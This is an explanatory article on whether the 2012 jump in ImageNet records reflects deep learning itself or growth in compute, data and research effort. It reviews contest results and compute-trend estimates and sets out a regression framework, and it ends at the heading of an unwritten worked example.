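# Did Deep Learning Bend Benchmark Progress Once Compute, Data and Research Effort Are Counted?

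## What happened to benchmark records in 2012, and what might explain it?

Deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods built on neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large set of simple units, each of which computes an output from a weighted average of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the 1950s, though for long periods most of the field preferred other methods. In 2012 a deep network won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years deep networks held the best results in image recognition and several other fields.

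A benchmark is a set task with test examples and a scoring rule, which makes results from different laboratories and years roughly comparable. The record on a benchmark is the best result published by a given date. Records in image recognition improved faster after 2012 than before. In the same years, researchers also used far more computing power and larger datasets, and more people worked in the field. These inputs might have improved the records whatever method the field had adopted, so the question is whether any change in the records remains after accounting for them.

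### The ImageNet contest

Most accounts of 2012 rest on one benchmark, ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building it in 2007, according to Understanding AI's newsletter history *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images in 101 categories. ImageNet, which she published in 2009, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, labeled by workers her team hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It attracted little notice, and Li turned part of it into a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which first ran in 2010.

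The classification task uses 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports roughly 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images. The usual score is the top-5 error, which is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five labels the system ranks as most probable. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5 percent.

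*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives the winning errors from 2010 to 2014. The 2015 figure is from the winning Microsoft Research team. The last column uses the natural logarithm of the error, so an improvement of 0.1 means the error fell by about 10 percent, whatever its starting point.

| Year | Winning top-5 error (percent) | Improvement on the previous year (percentage points) | Improvement in natural-log error |
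|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 0.63 |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, classifiers that separate categories by the widest possible gap. These ran on features that people had designed, such as SIFT, a numerical description of the edges around a point in the image, rather than on raw pixels. The 2012 winner was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image and learns those filters from the training data. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built it and entered it under the team name SuperVision, but nearly everyone now calls it AlexNet. Every winner from 2013 to 2015 was also a convolutional network.

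ImageNet's 2012 results page lists an entry by AlexNet's team, SuperVision, with 16.4 percent error using only the supplied training images. It lists another at 15.3 percent, for which the team added training images from a larger ImageNet release. Many retellings mistakenly give the lower figure as AlexNet's error. Because that figure combines a gain from the method with a gain from more data, the 16.4 percent entry is better for comparison with other years.

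The same page lists the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using the older methods, at 26.2 percent error. Eight entries from three teams scored between 26.2 and 27.3 percent, and all eight used Fisher vectors, which condense thousands of local measurements, such as SIFT, into one long list of numbers for the whole image. None of them beat the 25.8 percent that won in 2011. Florent Perronnin, whose Fisher-vector system achieved that winning result, entered again in 2012 with a team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA. They scored 27.1 percent, although they reported an improvement of about 2 percent over their previous training recipe on validation images. Judging by the contest alone, the older approach's results hardly changed between 2011 and 2012.

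Results from different years of the contest can be compared only roughly, because the test changed. The number of training images stayed about the same, but the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. The new categories may have been a little easier or harder than the old ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained and tested their network on the 2010 version of the contest, which allows a comparison on the same categories. Its error was 17.0 percent, against 28.2 percent for that year's winner. With a gap that large on the same test, the change of categories can explain at most a small part of the improvement between years.

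### A jump, a faster pace, or both

A break is a lasting change in the path of a record series at a given date. It can be a level shift, a slope change, or both. A level shift is a one-time jump in the record beyond its earlier trend, after which the record improves at its old pace if nothing else changes. A slope change is a lasting change in the yearly rate of improvement.

One line of algebra holds the two apart. Let y(t) be minus the natural log of the winning error in year t, so that a higher value is better, and let D(t) be 0 before 2012 and 1 from 2012 on. Then

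y(t) = a + b(t − 2012) + c D(t) + d D(t)(t − 2012)

Here a is the value that the old trend would have reached in 2012, b is the old yearly rate of improvement, c is the level shift and d is the slope change. For the ImageNet series, b is 0.09, based on the single step between 2010 and 2011. Another year at that rate would have brought the error to 23.6 percent in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4 percent is about 30 percent lower, so c is 0.36. The yearly rate of improvement averaged 0.51 from 2012 to 2015, so d is 0.42. In percentage terms, the winning error fell by about 9 percent a year before the break and by about 40 percent a year after it.

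The change in slope matters more than the 2012 jump over any longer span. At the old pace, the error in 2015 would have been about 18 percent, five times the winner's 3.57 percent. In log terms this gap is 1.62, of which the 2012 jump accounts for 0.36 and the faster pace over the next three years accounts for 1.26. An explanation that covers only AlexNet's victory leaves more than three quarters of the change on this benchmark unexplained.

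However, the split between a one-time jump and a faster pace depends on the scale. In percentage points, the 2012 gain is nearly twice that of any other year, while the later pace of 4.3 points a year is less than double the earlier 2.4, so the series looks like a large jump followed by a modest speed-up. In log error, the 2012 gain is smaller than those of 2014 and 2015. On that scale, a line with no jump, only a faster pace of about 0.49 a year starting just after the 2011 contest, passes fairly close to every later winner. One contest a year is too few to distinguish a jump in 2012 from a steeper slope that began a few months earlier.

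One reason to prefer the log scale is that going from 2 to 1 percent error is surely harder than going from 50 to 49 percent, though both are one point. But no scale is right at very low error rates, because some images have wrong or arguable labels, and an error rate that comes partly from labels cannot keep shrinking by a constant proportion. Russakovsky and colleagues measured an error of 5.1 percent for a trained human annotator. By 2015 the contest was probably close to the level where label problems limit progress, which makes that year's 47 percent cut in error more remarkable and the series less useful for judging what came afterwards.

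### How many years of progress was AlexNet worth?

AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many years of progress at the earlier pace would have matched the jump of 2012. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) is part of a wider search for cases in which a technology suddenly leapt ahead of its trend. AlexNet's advance equalled 3 years of earlier progress when measured by the raw error rate, 4 years by the log of the error and 6 years by its inverse (one divided by the error rate). The group concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of these scales.

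The gain from 2011 to 2012 was 3.9 times the gain from 2010 to 2011 in raw error, 5.1 times in log error and 6.7 times in inverse error. Subtracting the one year of progress expected anyway leaves 2.9, 4.1 and 5.7 extra years of progress at the earlier pace. These figures measure only the level shift in 2012 and exclude the faster pace afterwards.

The whole calculation depends on the pace of progress before AlexNet, for which there are only two data points. AI Impacts reasonably call the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Two points fit a straight line perfectly on every scale, so the data give no grounds for choosing among raw, log and inverse error. AI Impacts chose on general plausibility and thought the raw scale the least likely to be linear. Two points are also too few to estimate noise. With a third or fourth earlier contest, one could see how far winners usually stray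 from their own trend and whether 2012 strayed further.

How much this matters becomes plain if one moves the 2011 winner by a single percentage point and repeats the sum.

| Error of the 2011 winner (percent) | Years of progress, raw error | Years, log error | Years, inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 (one point better) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8 (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8 (one point worse) | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

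The 2011 winning score could easily have been a point worse or better. A point worse, and AlexNet's gain would have equaled more than ten years of progress on the inverse scale, while a point better would have reduced it to between one and a half and three years. The random choice of test images moves a score by only about a tenth of a point, since there were 150,000 of them. But a third of the categories were new in 2011, and the winning score also depends on which teams enter. Eleven teams took part in 2010, and the second contest drew fewer entries than the first, as Understanding AI notes. The small number of entries may have made the contest's early pace look slower than the research field's real progress.

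The jump itself is much more certain than its value in years. Extending the earlier trend gives a forecast for 2012 of between 23.4 and 23.8 percent, depending on the scale used, and the actual figure of 16.4 percent is far below that range. Converting the jump into years is less certain because it means dividing by the earlier yearly pace of improvement, which comes from only two contests. The estimated change in slope has the same weakness, since its "old pace" of 9 percent a year comes from the same two contests. A benchmark with a longer history before 2012 would give a more reliable estimate, but ImageNet doesn't have one.

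### Three accounts of the break

Suppose that benchmark progress did change around 2012, probably in both level and slope. There are three accounts of why, which differ in how much credit they give the method and how much they give the resources behind it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave reasons for all three in a single paper, so these are not the positions of rival camps.

On **the new-method account**, deep learning was simply a better way to build a vision system. Yann LeCun heard Krizhevsky present the results in Florence in October 2012 and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to a report repeated by Understanding AI. Russakovsky and colleagues also describe 2012 as a turning point. Both statements date the break but explain little about its cause, and LeCun had himself developed convolutional networks about twenty years earlier.

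The contest's rules provide a better argument for this account. Every team that kept to the supplied data trained on the same images, so the size of the dataset cannot explain why one team had an error of 16.4 percent and the next 26.2. SuperVision also led on the contest's second task, which required systems to mark the object's position as well as name it. Its error there was 34.2 percent with only the supplied images, against 50.0 percent for the best entry from any other team, according to ImageNet's results page.

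Krizhevsky and colleagues list several new or unusual features of their network and rank the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the most important. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Older networks used S-shaped functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flatten out for large inputs and so slow down learning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangents. The team also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off units at random during training so that the network relies less on memorising its examples. Depth also seemed to matter, since removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, even though none held more than 1 percent of the network's parameters (the weights adjusted during training).

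The measured effects of the individual parts account for only about 1.5 points of a gap of nearly ten in top-5 error. Normalising the activity of neighbouring filters cut the error by 1.2 points, and changing how the network pools nearby outputs cut it by 0.3. The reported gain from ReLUs is faster training, which is primarily a saving of compute, and the team credits Nair and Hinton with the unit. If "new method" means these additions, the case that a new method explains the record is weaker than the contest result suggests. The case is stronger if the phrase means learning features from pixels instead of designing them, but that idea was old by 2012.

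According to the **resource account**, AlexNet was a 1980s method that finally had enough data and computing power. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a many-layered network should change, became widely known through a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques, but later attempts at larger and more complex images went badly, and interest faded. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

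A comparison of network sizes supports the view that faster processors and more data help explain the 2012 result. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's 1998 document-recognition network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many, with few differences in architecture. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network of AlexNet's size, and no collection of labelled images was large enough for it. The Toronto team also compared their full network, which ran on two graphics processors, with a version that had half as many filters in each convolutional layer and fitted on one. The full network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower, and the team thought the comparison somewhat favoured the smaller network. They added that all their experiments suggested results would improve simply with faster processors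 and bigger datasets.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that general methods that make use of growing computation have in the long run beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of the task. In computer vision, he wrote, early methods searched for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features, but the field has since discarded all of these for neural networks that assume little beyond convolution and a few invariances. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) examined twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and found a trend towards general-purpose learning and heavier use of computation. This trend is evidence that researchers changed their methods, but it doesn't measure how much their results improved because of the change.

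The 2012 result is hard to explain by resources alone, because the resources were not scarce. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two consumer graphics cards (Nvidia GTX 580s). Any serious team in the contest could have had the same hardware, and every team had the same images, yet only one had an error rate below 25 percent. Sutton's account also leaves room for method, since he writes that massive computation became available and that "a means was found to put it to good use".

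On **the complements account**, deep learning mattered because it could turn extra data and compute into lower error where other methods could not. Economists call two things complements when each raises the value of the other. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that methods that depend on careful engineering by hand "do not scale as well" as a powerful general-purpose learning procedure. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker makes a less flattering version of the argument, that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software that happen to exist, without necessarily being inherently better than its rivals.

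Fei-Fei Li has described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and graphics processors came together for the first time. Nvidia designed its graphics processors for video games, and in 2006 it released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use them for other work. Few wanted it at first, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009. Backpropagation breaks up easily into many small calculations that can run side by side, which is what these chips do best. Understanding AI estimates that two graphics cards trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have.

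Several of AlexNet's new techniques mainly served to make more computation worth using. The Toronto team wrote that with the older S-shaped units they could not have experimented with networks that large. They also enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 with shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and said that overfitting would otherwise have forced them to use much smaller networks. It is therefore hard to credit the resulting gain to the methods or the resources alone.

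Still, the older methods also improved with scale. The Xerox and INRIA team submitted two versions of its system in 2012. The first described each image with 64,000 numbers and had an error of 33.4 percent. The second used about a million numbers and had an error of 27.1 percent. That is a sizeable gain from a larger description of the same images, and the complements account holds only if such gains run out well before those of neural networks do. One contest cannot show whether they would have run out, so settling the question takes experiments that give old methods the newer resources.

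The accounts also call for different comparisons with AlexNet. To separate the new-method and resource accounts, one would compare it with LeCun's network of the 1990s, enlarged a thousandfold and trained with the data and hardware of 2012. The further that network fell short of AlexNet, the more of the gain would be due to the innovations in between rather than to resources. The complements account depends more on how much the Fisher-vector systems would have improved with the same extra computing power. The three accounts also imply different patterns in a series of records. If the new method is better at any given level of inputs, a break in the trend should remain after adjusting for inputs, whereas under the resource account it should disappear. If method and inputs are complements, each further doubling of data or compute should lower the error by more after 2012 than before.

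## How fast did compute, data and research effort grow before and after 2012?

Checking whether a break in benchmark progress remains after adjusting for inputs requires a time series for each input. The best series is for training compute, which began growing much faster around 2010. Image datasets grew slowly until about 2016, and the ImageNet contest's training set hardly changed. Research effort is the hardest input to measure, but the number of teams in the contest rose only after AlexNet won.

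### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly additions and multiplications, that it takes to train a system. Few papers report it, so researchers estimate it from other details. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the two usual methods in detail in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

One method counts operations from the design of the network:

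training compute = 3 × operations per forward pass × training examples × epochs

A forward pass runs one example through the network, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass, which follows each forward pass, works out how to change the weights, and takes about twice as many operations.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

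Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. Papers rarely report it, so the figure used is usually a guess, typically 30 or 40 percent.

In OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez applied both methods to AlexNet. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each counted as two operations, and it trained on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, which gives about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The hardware method gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, based on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, running for five and a half days at 33 percent utilisation.

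The match is closer than one should usually expect. The hardware method would give only 1.5 × 10^17 for AlexNet at 10 percent utilisation, a common assumption in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). When Epoch compared the two methods on a few systems that allowed both, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, but those systems are unusually well documented. For others, Epoch often had to guess the graphics card from the year of the paper.

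### When compute growth sped up

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects compute estimates for 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance on earlier results or use in a notable setting. In straight-line fits to the logarithm of compute over time, compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 (19 systems, 95 percent interval 17.0 to 29.3 months) and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 (72 systems, 95 percent interval 4.3 to 9.0 months).

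Researchers' compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year before 2010 and about 4.3 a year afterward. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so compute was growing roughly as fast as chips improved. OpenAI attributes the much faster later growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

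The 72 systems in the second period are "regular-scale" ones. In late 2015, companies began to train some much larger systems, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate trend. They weren't fully confident in this division, but it matters little for the first years after 2012.

The team's more detailed regressions show that the growth rates also change little if the new period starts in 2010 instead of 2012.

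| Systems | Period | Number of systems | Doubling time in months (95 percent interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) | 1.5 times |
| All domains | 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6–25.0) | 1.5 times |
| All domains, regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 77 | 5.6 (5.1–6.2) | 4.4 times |
| All domains, regular-scale | 2012–2022 | 72 | 5.7 (4.9–6.7) | 4.3 times |
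| Vision only | 2009–2022 | 25 | 6.0 (5.1–7.4) | 4.0 times |

The headline figure of 5.7 months from 72 systems seems to come from the sample that starts in 2012, since the one that starts in 2010 has 77 systems. The choice of sample barely changes the growth rate, but the interval in the paper's summary is considerably wider than the interval for either sample in the detailed regressions.

These results are good evidence that growth sped up, but weak evidence of when it did. Moving the boundary by two years regroups only a handful of systems, which hardly changes lines fitted over a decade or more. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump at the transition. With the boundary at 2010, the old trend ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the new one starts at about 4 × 10^14, so the two lines nearly meet. With the boundary at 2012, the old trend ends at about 3 × 10^15 FLOP and the new one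 starts about thirteen times higher, at 4 × 10^16. This gap could appear without any jump if growth had already sped up in 2010 and the old line was too flat to follow it. Testing for a jump in 2012 might therefore make two years of faster growth look like a sudden rise.

Sevilla and colleagues think 2010 is the better starting date for the deep learning era, although they say this is open to reasonable debate. They mainly cite work that came before AlexNet. Some earlier models were at least as large. Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and their networks clearly beat previous results on handwritten digits in 2010 and later won a traffic sign recognition contest. Convolutional networks ran on graphics processors as early as 2006. Sometime between 2009 and early 2012, the leading speech recognition laboratories came to expect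 major advances from deep learning.

If they are right, compute began to accelerate about two years before progress on ImageNet did. This delay is hard to explain if more compute lowers the error whatever the method, but easier if the extra compute went into neural networks while the contest's winners were still using other methods, as the available estimates suggest.

The pace after 2012 is also less certain than the table implies. Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which means it grew more than elevenfold a year. A 2019 addendum to their analysis extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012. OpenAI's estimates agree well with those of Sevilla and colleagues before 2012 but not after. OpenAI had only about 15 systems from after 2012, and it chose well-known ones that used a lot of compute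 for their time.

Sevilla and colleagues came close to OpenAI's figure when they used their own data for roughly the same years, from AlexNet to the end of 2017. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months with all 31 systems in one trend and 4.5 months without the largest ones. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of years and from whether to include unusually large systems such as AlphaGo. It still matters greatly for any adjustment for inputs, because over three years compute grows about 1,500-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 80-fold at Sevilla and colleagues' overall rate.

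Compute has kept growing at the faster pace. Epoch AI reports that compute for notable systems has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, although its regression table gives 4.7, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Because compute had a lasting slope change, a lasting slope change in the benchmark records is not enough to show that deep learning was a better method.

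### Growth in training data

Unlike compute, the contest's training set did not grow after 2012. It stayed at about 1.28 million images, so more data cannot explain why teams that used only those images did better in 2015 than AlexNet had in 2012. The large increase in labelled images came before 2012, with the move from collections like Caltech 101 to ImageNet. The contest's 2010 and 2011 winners had already trained on ImageNet.

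Image datasets grew much more slowly than compute. In Epoch's *Trends in training dataset sizes*, the training sets of 55 vision systems grew by about 23 percent a year, or 0.09 orders of magnitude (95 percent interval 20 to 29 percent). About a third of the vision systems between 1998 and 2016 trained on ImageNet or MNIST, a set of about 60,000 handwritten digits. Language datasets grew by about 66 percent a year across 79 systems.

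Dataset growth may have sped up later. Much larger datasets appeared after 2014 or 2015, although Epoch's researchers warned that this could be an artefact of their small sample. ImageNet remained the largest image set in their data until about 2016, when a few far larger ones began to appear, up to Google's JFT-3B with 3 billion images. For language, Epoch AI later estimated that data had grown 3.7 times a year since 2010. That is far above the earlier figure, but the earlier series goes back to 1990 and the two samples differ. Neither series shows a change in growth in 2012 itself, so data is unlikely to explain a break at that date.

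Data becomes important for ImageNet records after the contest's early years, because a team can first train a network on an outside collection and then adapt it to ImageNet's categories. One such collection, JFT-3B, has more than 2,000 times as many images as the contest's training set. OpenAI's CLIP, a system that learns from images paired with text, used 400 million pairs in 2021, and Google's ALIGN used 1.6 billion. If a long record series listed ImageNet's 1.28 million images as the data for every system, it would omit this increase, and readers would attribute the resulting gains to something else.

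Even a correct count of images is a crude measure of data. A tiny thumbnail and a high-resolution photograph each count as one image, though the photograph probably contains more information. Counting bytes gives too much weight to large images, because a picture with ten times as many pixels holds less information than ten different pictures. Epoch chose to count unique examples, so AlexNet's shifted and mirrored copies of its training images add nothing to the total, even though they were useful.

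### Growth in research effort

Research effort means the people and attempts behind a record. For ImageNet, the most direct measure is participation in the contest. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 11 teams took part in 2010 and 10 in 2011 and 2012 combined. Participation rose to 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, and the 2014 teams submitted 123 entries.

The 2012 ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won, had fewer competitors than the first contest in 2010, so growing participation cannot explain that year's jump in performance. Participation more than tripled between 2010 and 2014, and this may well have contributed to the faster improvement after 2012. Many of the new teams probably joined because of AlexNet's result, which makes it harder to decide how a test should account for them.

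A count of teams is a rough guide to effort because it gives a lone student the same weight as a corporate laboratory and leaves out everyone who tested a system on ImageNet without entering the contest. It also includes teams that weren't trying for the classification record, particularly after the organisers added an object-detection task in 2013. Counting entries instead would give extra weight to teams that submitted several versions of much the same system, as some of the Fisher-vector teams did in 2012.

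Broader measures of research effort could serve as rough controls for the growth of the field, but they don't measure how many attempts it took to set a particular record. Submissions to the main conferences, such as CVPR for computer vision and NeurIPS for machine learning, include work on many problems besides image classification. Researchers often resubmit rejected papers, so the same work can be counted more than once. Yearly totals of AI papers, such as those in Stanford University's AI Index, depend on which journals and conferences a database covers and which papers it labels as AI. Counting authors avoids treating every paper as equal effort, but it treats someone who spent a week on a project the same as someone who spent a year.

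### Measurement gaps that matter for a test

The most serious gap is in vision before 2012. Epoch AI's table of compute estimates since 2010, the best available series, has only 13 vision systems before AlexNet. Nearly all are neural networks. One is named for ImageNet, and it came from the University of Toronto only a few months before AlexNet. The table omits the winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, so it has no compute estimates for the two results that define the benchmark's old trend.

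Filling the gap would also require a different calculation, because the winners of those years did not train neural networks and the formula based on forward and backward passes doesn't apply. The hardware method could work, but only if the teams had recorded their processors and running times.

AlexNet was a large system for its time but not an exceptional one. It used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, about nine times as much as the largest vision system of 2011 in the table. But a system that Google published in July 2012, which learned visual features without labels, used 6.0 × 10^17. The estimates for the earlier systems are too scattered to show a trend, varying by a factor of about 1,700 within little more than two years.

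Compute estimates for older systems are also much less precise. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of 2 or 3 for systems after 2012, but only within a factor of 10 for earlier ones. A tenfold error equals about six years of compute growth at the old pace, while a threefold error equals about nine months at the new pace. Random errors in measuring an input tend to make it look less important than it is, so a test that relied heavily on the older estimates could understate compute's contribution and leave too much of the improvement unexplained.

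The estimates also leave out trial runs. Teams usually train many trial versions before they settle on a design, but Epoch AI recommends counting only the final training run because papers seldom report the trials. If trials always used, say, ten times as much compute as the final run, leaving them out would not affect the growth rate. But if cheaper computing let teams run more trials for each published system, the series would understate how fast teams' total compute grew.

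Compute estimates may not even cover all of the final run. Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 16.4 percent error by averaging the predictions of five networks, while one network alone had an error of 18.2 percent. The usual compute estimate for AlexNet covers one network, or about a fifth of the training behind the winning entry. Later winners also combined several networks, and the number varied.

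Finally, not all milestone systems are record holders, so using the field's average growth in a test of ImageNet records would probably overstate how much compute the winners gained from 2012 to 2015. According to Epoch's table, GoogLeNet, the basis of the winning entry in 2014, took 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP to train, about three times as much as AlexNet in 2012. VGG16, from the University of Oxford team that came second in 2014, took 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 26 times as much as AlexNet. ResNet-152, one of the networks behind Microsoft's victory in 2015, took 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about 21 times as much as AlexNet. That is growth of 2.8 times a year, well below the field-wide rate.

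The choice of milestones can also hide the effect of better methods. Sevilla and colleagues excluded five systems that used unusually little compute for their time. This makes sense for estimating a trend in compute, but a better method would produce strong results from little compute. OpenAI also left several influential results with modest compute out of its trend, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Separating the effect of methods from that of inputs requires knowing how much compute the record-holding system used at each date, even if it used little.

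## How can a regression tell a new method from a rise in inputs?

A regression with several explanatory variables estimates how the outcome changes with each one while the others stay fixed. The break equation for the ImageNet winners was a regression on time alone. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series, and medical and education researchers often use it to judge a policy that began on a known date. In *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024) use the same equation to study Dutch pupils' test scores around the COVID school closures. They say the design's main weakness is that the estimated effect of the intervention includes the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time. The growth of compute also changed around 2012, so the equation has to include the inputs.

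### The equation with inputs added

As before, y(t) is minus the natural log of the winning error, and D(t) switches from 0 to 1 in 2012. Write C(t) for training compute, N(t) for the number of training images and R(t) for research effort, each divided by its 2012 value. Then

y(t) = a + b(t − 2012) + α log C(t) + β log N(t) + γ log R(t) + c D(t) + d D(t)(t − 2012) + noise

Because the logs of the inputs are all zero in 2012, a is the score that the old trend would have reached that year with the inputs that the 2012 winner had. The other coefficients have these meanings:

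- b is the residual trend before 2012, meaning the yearly improvement that would have continued if compute, data and effort had all stood still.
- α, β and γ are elasticities. If α is 0.1, one percent more compute goes with an error about 0.1 percent lower, and a doubling of compute with an error about 7 percent lower.
- c is the part of the 2012 jump that remains after allowing for any jump in the inputs.
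- d is the change in the residual trend after 2012.

Economists have used a similar method, called growth accounting, since the 1950s. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) breaks output growth into the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its elasticity, and a residual that economists interpret as technological progress. The residual also includes the effects of anything the inputs fail to measure. It was negative for several Latin American countries in the 1980s. Barro finds it hard to believe that people there had forgotten technology, and suggests that markets may have become less efficient. In the benchmark equation, c and d would likewise include the effects of better software libraries, unreported trial runs and anything else missing from the input series.

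### Why the score needs transforming first

An error rate cannot fall below zero, so equal increases in inputs cannot keep cutting it by the same number of percentage points. At the average pace of 2012 to 2015, one more year would have taken the winning error from 3.57 percent to below zero.

Taking logs removes this problem, and experiments support the resulting straight line. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained residual networks, the type that won in 2015, on slices of ImageNet containing from one to 800 images per category (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that point, the error fell as a power of the number of images, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The steepness of that line is the elasticity. For the same networks and images,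 it was 0.309 for top-1 error, which counts only the system's first guess, and 0.488 for top-5 error, so anyone who borrows an elasticity has to check which error it describes.

An alternative to minus log error is the log-odds of accuracy, log(accuracy/error), which has no limit in either direction. On that scale the ImageNet slope change is 0.43 a year instead of 0.42, but the excess jump in 2012 rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The choice matters little when errors are small, because the two measures are then almost equal.

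An error floor, such as the one ImageNet's label problems would create, matters more. Hestness and colleagues think most real tasks probably have one, although they had not reached it in their own experiments. If two percentage points of the ImageNet error were irreducible, subtracting them before taking logs would raise the slope change from 0.42 to 0.64 a year, because the later winners would have removed a much larger share of the reducible error. Nobody knows the right floor for the contest, so researchers should report results for more than one.

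### What each account predicts

Under the resource account, extra inputs explain the whole break, so c and d should both be close to zero. Under the new-method account, at least one of them should stay positive. A single better design makes c positive. If the new approach also led to more frequent small improvements, their combined effect makes d positive.

The complements account concerns the elasticities, so testing it requires a longer equation in which α becomes α + α′D(t), and β and γ are extended in the same way. Here α is the elasticity under the older methods, and α′ is the increase after 2012. If deep learning's advantage lay in making better use of compute, α′ should be positive.

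| Account | Level term c | Slope term d | Elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | near zero | near zero | the same before and after |
| New method, one better design | positive | near zero | the same before and after |
| New method, faster stream of improvements | near zero or positive | positive | the same before and after |
| Complements | depends on the inputs of 2012 | near zero | higher after 2012 |

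A simulation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the last row. Only 10 of the 1,000 possible variables in the simulated data mattered. An "expert" model used ten hand-picked variables, nine of them correct. It learned quickly and then stopped improving. A flexible model that considered all 1,000 variables, with a penalty that favoured using few of them, began well behind but overtook the expert as the data grew. The flexible model needed 175 observations to match what a model with exactly the right ten variables could do with 15, and used far more computation. By analogy, the elasticity of hand-designed image features would shrink towards zero, while that of neural networks would not.

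Hestness and colleagues found no such differences among neural networks. Two language models with quite different architectures had almost exactly the same data elasticity, about 0.066, and two speech systems shared an elasticity of about 0.30. Better designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. If this holds generally, improvements after 2012 should show up in c and d. But they compared neural networks only with each other, and varied data rather than compute, so the elasticity could still have risen when the field switched from Fisher vectors to neural networks.

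The table's rows are also harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. Suppose the true elasticity of compute rose by 0.1 in 2012, but an analyst fits the shorter equation with a single α. Compute grew by about 1.46 natural-log units a year after 2012, so the higher elasticity adds about 0.15 to the yearly improvement, which appears in the regression as a slope change. The higher elasticity can also appear as a level shift. If the old and new methods would have performed equally well at a hundredth of AlexNet's compute, an elasticity gap of 0.1 puts the new method ahead by 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, at AlexNet's scale. That is more than the whole excess jump of 2012. Values of c and d near zero would therefore be evidence against both the new-method and complements accounts, but positive values would not show which was right. Distinguishing the two accounts requires results from old and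 new systems that ran at several scales.

And if deep learning itself attracted the extra compute, all versions of the equation take away part of its effect.

### A worked example

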